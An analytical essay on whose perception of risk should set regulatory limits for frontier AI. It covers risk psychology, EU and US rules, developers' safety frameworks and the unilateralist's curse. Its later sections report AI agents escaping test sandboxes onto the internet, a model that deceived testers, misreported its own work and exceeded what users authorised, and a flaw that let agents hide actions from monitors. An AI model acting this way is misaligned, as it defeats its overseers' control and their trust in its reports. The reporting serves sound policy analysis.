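# Whose perceptions of AI risk should set regulatory risk tolerance

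## What a risk tolerance is and which judgments go into it

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a decision-maker will allow, given the benefits of an activity and the alternatives to it. Governments have long needed such limits for drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants, and they now need them for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a small number of companies ("developers") build and sell. The worst harms people fear from these models are mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI systems, and human extinction.

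Suppose a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a new model. Some of the experts the regulator consults put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe at a few per cent, and others think the chance is negligible. Hospitals and laboratories would find the model useful. Should the regulator allow the release?

A regulator has to judge how large a risk is and how much risk is acceptable. The first judgment is a risk estimate, which covers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The second sets the risk tolerance. Risk acceptance means going ahead after judging that the remaining risk lies within the tolerance. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* calls the acceptable level perhaps the "most widely sought quantity" in the management of hazardous technologies, because a technology whose risks fall below it can proceed without further worry.

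People can agree on the estimate and differ on the tolerance, or the reverse. Take three officials who must vote on the release (the names and numbers are invented):

| Official | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Highest chance the official would allow | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 2% | 0.1% | Refuse |
| Brook | 2% | 3% | Release |
| Cole | 0.05% | 0.1% | Release |

Adams and Brook read the evidence in the same way, but Brook would allow more risk because he expects the model to speed up medical research. Adams and Cole have the same tolerance, so a safety test that convinced Adams that the true chance was 0.05% would change her vote, but her tolerance would still be just as far below Brook's. Brook and Cole vote the same way but differ in both their risk estimates and their tolerances, so they could disagree about the next, slightly more dangerous model.

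Psychologists who study risky choices have a formula for this separation. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, give it as

RT(X) = PB(X) − b · PR(X)

where RT is a person's willingness to take the risky option X, PB is the benefit the person sees in it, PR is the risk the person sees in it, and b is the weight that the person puts on risk relative to benefit. If someone goes ahead only when the result is above zero, the most perceived risk she will take is PB/b. Her tolerance rises with the benefit she expects and falls as she becomes more averse to risk.

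In the formula, the weight b is a matter of values, but the expected benefit is partly a forecast, which can be wrong. If the model does nothing for medicine, Brook's 3% loses its justification even though his values have not changed. It is therefore a little too simple to call the estimate a matter of fact and the tolerance a matter of values.

### Whose perceptions compete

Work on AI safety uses the term in much the same sense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' safety policies, defines a tolerance as the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how the policies themselves rely on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats tying the criteria for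 accepting risk to actual harms as an unsolved problem, and assigns it to developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public. This list includes the three groups whose perceptions of risk compete.

Experts are people whose knowledge bears on the estimate. For AI, they include AI researchers, risk analysts and trained forecasters, who know different things and sometimes disagree. Members of the public know less about the technology but would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Developers know their own models best and also profit from releasing them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that an organisation deciding where to stop consider broadly recognised notions of unacceptable risk as well as its own tolerance.

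"Perceived risk", the number or rating a person gives when asked how risky something is, mixes an estimate with values. One respondent who calls a new AI model "very risky" may mean that many people will probably die. Another may think deaths unlikely but find it outrageous that a company should impose even a small chance of them. Comparing different groups' ratings therefore doesn't show whether they disagree about the estimate or the values. Researchers ran into this problem with nuclear power and pesticides decades before it arose with AI, and their measurements are still the usual starting point.

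### What behaviour reveals

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer society's risk tolerance from its behaviour, a method economists call revealed preferences. He took national accident records, estimated the risk of death and the benefit from a range of activities, and plotted one against the other. He assumed that the records were good enough to show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind those patterns would last long enough to guide future decisions.

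Starr's plot had one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary exposures such as electric power. At a given benefit, the voluntary curve was about 1,000 times higher, and he concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks greater than involuntary ones by roughly that factor. He also suggested that acceptable risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit, and that people judge other risks against the risk of death from disease.

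The famous factor of 1,000 rests on very little evidence. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found that the involuntary curve had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted new curves, voluntary risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 and involuntary risk with roughly the sixth power. The new curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between them. Starr's benefit estimates were also shaky. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but an equally reasonable method gave about $100.

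Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in which risks people accept. So the direction of Starr's finding is plausible, but a regulator should not put his number into a rule.

A deeper difficulty with inferring tolerance from behaviour is that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but not how dangerous people believed it to be. Someone who drives every day may accept the risk of driving or may underestimate it, and the accident record would be the same in both cases.

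### What ratings reveal

Another way to find out what risks people accept is to ask them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues gave 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise in 2013 with almost the same wording, and their account describes the procedure.

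Some participants rated the risk of dying from each item across society, ignoring benefits. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others against it, so an item twice as risky got a 20. Other participants rated benefits in the same way, ignoring risks. Everyone then judged whether each item could be riskier, was acceptable as it was, or was too risky, and by what factor. The researchers divided the perceived risk by that factor to get an acceptable level. If people rate an item at 50 and want it five times safer, its acceptable level is 10. Finally, everyone rated each item on nine seven-point scales, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it is new, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

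In 1978, respondents to the tolerance question answered that the item should be safer half the time, and that it could be riskier only 10% of the time. Perceived risk had little to do with perceived benefit. But the level of risk people found acceptable rose weakly with perceived benefit (correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups), which fits the idea that people will accept more risk for more gain.

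The nine scales overlapped so heavily that the researchers could reduce them to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is the part of perceived risk linked to harms that people see as catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and unfairly distributed. Unfamiliarity, usually called "unknown risk" in the literature, is the part linked to harms that people see as new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood by both science and those exposed. The boundary shifted slightly between 1978, when participants' answers grouped involuntary risks with unfamiliar ones, and 2013, when the answers tied them more closely to dread.

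The main limit of the 1978 study is its sample, a small, socially similar group that the researchers described as liberal and environmentally minded. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with a more varied group of 75 Americans recruited online, the ranking of the 30 items by risk had barely changed over 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83), and dread had become a stronger influence. They did not reproduce the results on tolerance, finding no significant link between the acceptable level of risk and benefit. Their participants also agreed less about how far risks should change than about how large the risks were.

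The two judgments can differ widely for individual items. The 2013 participants who rated risk gave handguns a 77, the highest of the 30 items, but on average wanted them hardly any safer. They gave motor vehicles only a 50 but wanted them almost eight times safer. These figures should be treated with caution because only 33 people gave them, and the same group apparently wanted skiing to be twelve times safer, which suggests that a few extreme answers distorted the averages. Still, the risk ratings alone would have been a poor guide to the demand for regulation.

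### Experts and the public

The contrast between experts and the public comes from a companion study that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They gave the 30 items to League members, students, members of a local business and service club, and a group of experts on risk. League members and students put nuclear power first. The experts put it much lower and rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

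The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed those estimates so closely that the researchers took the experts to mean only annual deaths by "risk". Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. The ratings of League members and students could be predicted almost perfectly from a combination of dread, the chance that an accident would kill, and the respondents' own guesses at deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

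A person's guess at how many people a technology could kill is a factual estimate, so experts can dispute it. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and put the odds against it in any year at about two million to one. The public's high risk rating for nuclear power therefore reflected both a disputable estimate of deaths and a dread of catastrophe that no death count could refute. The single rating does not show how much each contributed.

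The experts' way of rating risk also involves a choice. Annual deaths are close to what risk analysts call expected deaths, which they calculate by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible accident by its probability and adding the results. In an example from *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a 1% chance of five deaths and a 2% chance of one death make 0.07 expected deaths. He also quotes a typical statement from the nuclear debate, that a meltdown that kills 50,000 people, with a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year, adds only about 2% to the average health effects of reactor accidents. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who rates risks this way is treating 50,000 deaths at once as no worse than 50,000 deaths one by one, which is a value judgment, even if a defensible one. The results aren't always reassuring either,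 since a 2% chance of an event that kills a million people comes to 20,000 expected deaths.

Slovic brought this research together for a wide scientific audience in *Perception of risk* (1987). The standard picture, that lay ratings follow dread and unfamiliarity while expert ratings follow expected deaths, spread mainly through him. He argued that those who regulate health and safety need to understand how people think about risk, because well-meant policies may otherwise fail. This is a reason to study public perceptions, but it doesn't settle whether they should set the limit.

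The evidence that experts and the public judge risk differently is weaker than its fame suggests. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine existing empirical studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect judgments of risk. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, identified only one earlier test of accuracy, with 15 experts of mixed backgrounds. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that novelty and dread explain little of perceived risk, and that experts perceive risks much as the public does, except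 that they rate the risks they are responsible for managing drastically lower. He was not writing about AI developers, but the exception fits their position fairly well.

The experts of 1979 looked objective because they had death counts, or at least technical estimates, for most of the items on the list. No one has a count of past AI catastrophes, so an AI researcher who puts the risk at 3% is offering a judgment. It may be well informed, but it may also reflect some of the researcher's own dread or optimism.

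In a guide to risk controversies written for a National Academies report, Fischhoff rejects the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk as misconceived, and traces part of the conflict to laypeople and experts "solving different problems". A regulator who wants to use people's perceptions has to ask separately for their estimate of the risk and their tolerance for it, then decide whose answer to use for each.

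There are two broad positions on who should set a risk tolerance. The technocratic position is that specialists should both estimate the risk and set the tolerance, by weighing expected harms against benefits, because limits that follow public fear will spend effort on the wrong dangers. Technocrats often start from evidence that people misjudge risk. For example, Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi observe in *Risk Within Reason* that people have great difficulty telling a risk of one in ten million from one a hundred times larger. The democratic position is that specialists may estimate the risk, but the people who would bear it should decide how much is too much, and may count dread and the lack of consent among their reasons.

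## Who sets the tolerance for AI risk today

As of October 2026, developers in both the European Union and the United States mostly decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, so neither the technocratic nor the democratic position describes current practice. The two systems differ mainly in how much of that decision a company has to explain, and to whom.

### The European Union

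The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the rules on accepting risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under this chapter.

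A company that signs the Code starts by writing a "framework" for managing risk. It must describe and justify its acceptance criteria, the tests it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each type of risk, the company normally defines a series of tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. These tiers are capability thresholds, and adding risk estimates to them is optional.

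Next, the company studies the model. It lists the ways the model could cause large-scale harm, runs tests, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". The company then compares the results with its own tiers. It has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the company judges the risks acceptable, individually and together, it may go ahead. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

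Finally, the company sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the body within the European Commission that oversees these duties. The report gives the company's detailed reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 working days late. Under this procedure, the company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

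Suppose two companies build equally dangerous models. One shares the 0.1% tolerance of Adams, the cautious official in the earlier example, and the other shares Brook's 3%. Both could plausibly write frameworks that satisfy the Code, but the first would hold its model back and the second would release it.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Going by the wording of the Code, it could reject a framework whose tiers nobody can measure, or an acceptance decision that leaves no safety margin. It could also find that the reasons in a report don't support the conclusion. Rejecting the tolerance itself would be harder, because the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. The Commission would have to argue that the company's tiers were not "appropriate", the Code's word. It has some room to do so, because signatories agree to read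 the Code in line with any guidance from the AI Office and recognise the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete. If the AI Office issued guidance on how much risk is acceptable, it would in effect be setting the tolerance.

The public has only a small part in this procedure. The Code lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather information, but they are meant to show how models affect people, which helps with the risk estimate. A company must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed. It could apparently comply by saying they have no influence.

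### The United States

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. By August the administration had worked out a framework for these reviews, and leading companies had agreed to it at a White House meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The public therefore cannot check whether it contains a limit on risk.

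On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers for AI. The accord is public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

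None of the accord's four layers specifies a tolerable level of risk. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and the company decides what it intends. A company that accepted a 3% chance of catastrophe could pass such an audit if its controls worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

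The government has nevertheless overruled one developer. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. The administration first became concerned about the most capable models in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer and argues that the review programme is now voluntary "in name only". Others may read the government's motives differently, but if safety was the reason, the government applied its own, unpublished risk tolerance.

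Among state laws, California's SB 53 comes closest to the European approach. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, the law requires large developers to publish frameworks describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models used only inside the company. A developer that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law thus lets each developer set its own risk tolerance. The public can hold a developer to its published framework, but the possible fine also gives the developer a reason to promise little or to word its promises vaguely.

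### What developers have written down

Both the Code and SB 53 depend on what companies put in their frameworks, so it matters how clearly those frameworks define a tolerance. The most detailed evidence comes from the same review, in which researchers at the organisation SaferAI graded the published frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and so on up to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers averaged the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

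Meta scored highest of all the developers on defining a risk tolerance, with only 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. These scores combine several criteria, on which the companies' results varied widely. Meta got 75% for describing a tolerance in words, because its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent in each area of risk. No developer got more than 10% for stating a tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and nearly all got 0% for seeking guidance from outside experts or the public about what the tolerance should be.

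Google DeepMind's framework places its critical thresholds at capabilities that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm", but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe", so an outsider could hardly show that the company had broken the rule. xAI is more exact about severity, with a threshold for deliberate misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But neither company gives a probability for these figures. xAI's figure, for example, doesn't show whether the company would accept a one in ten chance of 100 deaths or only a one in ten million chance.

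Some of the frameworks also tie a company's tolerance to its competitors' behaviour. The version of Anthropic's framework that the researchers graded allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already built a model with the same dangerous capabilities and without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. The argument makes sense for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the tolerance for all of them.

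The exact scores deserve some caution. The researchers graded documents, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. Anthropic replaced the graded version of its policy in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework.

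The researchers concede that their standard is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 39% in the part of the assessment that includes risk tolerance, compared with 75% for governance. This suggests that the industry hasn't yet worked out how to state a tolerance well. Lack of know-how is a weaker excuse for the zeros on outside input, since a company doesn't need better risk science to ask people what they think.

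### Who experts think should set it

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who ought to be setting limits of this kind. They invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Most of the invitations went to a network of policy advisers run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, and the rest to AI researchers outside it. Participants could rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 of them answered on who should set thresholds:

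| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts disagreed most with the one that AI companies alone should set thresholds. The United States comes close to that arrangement. The European system looks more like governments and companies acting together, which the survey illustrated with governments setting outer bounds and general guidance while companies set the individual thresholds. On average, the experts neither favoured nor opposed this. A poll of experts can't settle whether it is legitimate for developers to accept risk on everyone's behalf.

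The experts agreed most strongly that academic and research institutions should have a say (1.43), followed by civil society organisations, intergovernmental bodies, AI companies, the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and, last, the general public (0.66). Some participants worried that laypeople lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. The experts were neutral (−0.02) about basing risk thresholds on the risks that people accept in everyday life, which was Starr's method. They gave mild and almost equal support to expert opinion, limits borrowed from other dangerous industries, and cost-benefit analysis.

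The survey has some weaknesses as a guide to expert opinion. It used "thresholds" for several kinds of limit, including limits on computing power, so the answers are not only about risk tolerance. Its statements largely assumed that thresholds are desirable, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. The participants answered in 2024, so they were not reacting to the final Code, SB 53 or the White House accord.

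Alongside the survey, the researchers held a public consultation on the OECD's AI website. Its 45 participants had heard about it through a blog post, email or LinkedIn and chose to respond, so their answers do not show how common each view is among the public. A representative survey can estimate this because researchers select a group of respondents that resembles the whole population and ask them all the same questions.

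The consultation consisted of six open questions, starting with which publications on AI risk thresholds people had found useful. The 45 participants clearly followed the subject already. They recommended 79 resources, nearly half of them academic papers, and at least three had also taken the expert survey. Eight stressed the importance of consulting the public about where to set thresholds, but none of the six questions was about how much risk the participants themselves would accept.

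## Whether developers may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

Whether developers may accept the risk on everyone's behalf depends on how their risk tolerance compares with the public's, and on whether the arrangement would be fair even if the two matched. If they did match, leaving the decision to developers would do less harm, since they would mostly refuse the models that the public would refuse. It would still be odd for a few companies to decide what risk of death eight billion people must accept.

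### Whether developers have a larger appetite for risk

No one seems to have surveyed both the leaders or staff of AI companies and the public on how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. The companies' frameworks don't fill this gap. A company that doesn't state a tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that an implied tolerance is hard for outsiders to scrutinise. The frameworks are especially vague about loss of control. xAI doesn't state a tolerance for it, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for models with unintended goals exploratory and sets no criteria for accepting risk at those thresholds.

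Leaders of AI companies have spoken publicly about the risk of catastrophe, and the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) cites several of their statements in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. In interviews in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". The same year, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk at between 10% and 25%. In May 2023, both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI. Their views may have changed since then.

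Amodei's figure of 10% to 25% is an estimate of the risk, and may not be the level he would tolerate. Suppose one company leader believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% if her company stops, because its rivals will carry on, and 19% if it continues, because its safety research helps everyone (the numbers are invented). She could have a tolerance close to zero and still continue. Another leader believes the chance is 5% if his company stops and 20% if it continues. By continuing, he accepts 15 percentage points of extra risk, yet in an interview both leaders would say the risk is about 20%.

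Häggström offers four explanations for why leaders who know about the risk continue anyway, while admitting that it is easy to be uncharitable about other people's psychology. They may think that someone else will build the technology if they don't, that humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first, or that they can solve the safety problems in time. They also face commercial pressure, which is the only explanation that clearly suggests a greater willingness to accept risk. Confidence about safety lowers their estimate of the risk, and beliefs about rivals change what they think would happen if they stopped.

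Selection is still one reason to expect a larger appetite for risk inside the companies. In another invented example, 100 engineers all put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, but 60 of them would accept at most 1% and the other 40 would accept 10%. If the 60 leave or never apply, the company employs only the 40, who make the same estimate but would accept ten times as much risk. Selection can also lower the estimates inside a company, if the people who stay are those who think the danger is small.

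*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how strong such effects might be. Researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Before the event, the median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The survey team attributed the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to differences in wording and timing. In this case selection favoured people who were more alarmed, and the survey measured estimates of risk rather than willingness to accept it. But choosing a career is a bigger commitment than attending a talk, so selection among developers may be stronger. However, some people join AI companies because they find the risk unacceptable and hope to reduce it from inside.

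Private benefit is another reason developers may accept more risk than the public. Tolerance rises with expected benefit, so a company leader who expects wealth, influence and scientific credit from a new model will accept more risk than a member of the public with identical values who expects only a better chatbot. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) cites earlier psychological research finding that people are often, though not always, more cautious when they decide for others, which could offset this effect. On balance, developers probably do have the larger appetite for risk, but nobody can say by how much.

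### What the decisions of 2026 reveal

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The risk that Anthropic will accept from a model therefore now depends partly on its lead over competitors, which the people exposed to the model cannot influence.

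In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the company announced that it had paused training of its most powerful models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which required about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models used.

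In September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sealed environments and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company now trains these models offline, using stored copies of web pages.

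OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of The Wall Street Journal's report, says large developers rarely abandon a release over safety. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks unaided, so OpenAI gave up something commercially valuable by shelving it.

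These decisions count against the view that commercial pressure always prevails. But they don't show how much risk OpenAI would tolerate, for much the same reason that accident records didn't show how much the public would. OpenAI did not say how likely it thought the model was to cause a catastrophe, or what likelihood it would have accepted. Customers also dislike a product that misreports its own work, so a company unconcerned about catastrophe might have made the same choice. And because the model did worse than its predecessor, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applies a fixed limit or requires each model to be no worse than the last.

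The bar Jain described may also be higher for releases than for internal work. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe everywhere but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. Yet the models that broke into Hugging Face were test copies, including one of an unreleased model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Developers therefore accept risk on other people's behalf when they train and test a model, and a regulator who looked only at releases would miss that risk.

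OpenAI itself decided when to end its pauses. On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its safeguards in live use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

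### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer had the public's tolerance for risk, leaving each to decide alone would lead to too many releases. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. When any one of several actors can go ahead without the others, the action happens if a single actor judges that it would do more good than harm. The decision therefore falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate. Because every estimate contains some error, that one is likely to be too favourable. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

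Suppose that five developers could each release a certain kind of model, and that the release would in fact be unacceptably risky. Each developer has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it acceptable (an invented figure). The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With p for the chance of error and N for the number of developers, the chance that at least one releases the model is

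1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Although each company is right four times out of five, at least one of them releases the dangerous model two times out of three. With a single developer, that would happen one time in five.

Nobody in this example is greedy, and the errors are random. If commercial pressure raised each developer's chance of error to 30%, the chance that at least one of them errs would be 83%. If all five relied on the same tests and made the same mistakes, it would be only 20%. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they read the same research but keep many of their test results private. The model also assumes that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it, which is doubtful for AI because one company may guard its model better than another.

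Actors who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by requiring a margin of safety. In one version of the model, the true value of an action varies around zero and each actor's estimate has a typical error of one unit. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. By this reasoning, a developer should become more cautious as the number of capable rivals grows. Some frameworks contain clauses with the opposite effect, which let a company relax its safeguards once a rival has moved first.

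A majority vote would do more to prevent a wrong release. If three of the five developers in the example had to agree, the chance of one would fall from 67% to about 6%. But Bostrom and colleagues object that if only capable actors vote, the vote may exclude people who lack the capability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among AI developers would leave out everyone who decided against becoming one. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone affected, as in the case of a project that two of three capable actors support but almost all of the millions affected oppose.

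*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have often done good, and Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably disagreed with leaking them. But they reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. The historical record is even less help for extinction, since nobody would survive to record the failure.

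### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

The curse is an argument about mistakes. A separate complaint is that developers have no right to make this decision for others, even if they make it well. Sven Ove Hansson and his fellow philosopher Hélène Hermansson designed a tool for examining complaints of this kind. It distinguishes three roles in any decision about risk: the people exposed to the risk, the people who benefit, and the people who decide. One person can have several roles. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, set out the seven questions that go with the model, which can also be put to an AI developer:

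| Question | Answer for a powerful AI model |
|---|---|
| How far do the exposed people benefit? | Many gain as users or patients, others very little |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Disputed: everyone shares the risk of extinction, but a few people get most of the profit |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Yes for limited harms, no for extinction |
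| How far do the exposed people decide? | Very little, except through governments that could regulate |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | No: companies publish some test results, but not the chance of catastrophe they accept |
| Can some of them not be informed or included? | Yes, including young children and future generations |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes |

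Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), a later version of the method, adds a step for identifying ethically problematic combinations of roles. According to *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to blockchain systems, one such combination is deciding on a risk and benefiting from it without bearing a matching share of the exposure, which encourages risk-taking and weakens accountability.

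Developers would die with everyone else in an extinction, but they stand to gain far more than most people from taking the same personal risk. Smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, would mostly hurt others.

The model doesn't settle the question, because it gives no weights to the seven answers, and its inventors accept that what counts as fair depends on one's moral theory. It is more useful for separating responsibility for safety from authority to set the risk limit, which developers' critics and defenders often treat as the same thing. International nuclear principles give the operator the main responsibility for safety, but they also call for an independent regulator and limit the radiation dose that any individual may receive. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand would place the main responsibility on whoever decides to start the activity and benefits from it. AI developers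 could likewise be responsible for keeping risk below a limit set by someone else.

Häggström goes further and argues that what the leading companies are doing is morally impermissible. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two family members. Anyone sane would refuse. A developer releasing a powerful model offers much larger benefits, but it risks vastly more lives, doesn't know the probability of killing them, and, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people it puts at risk.

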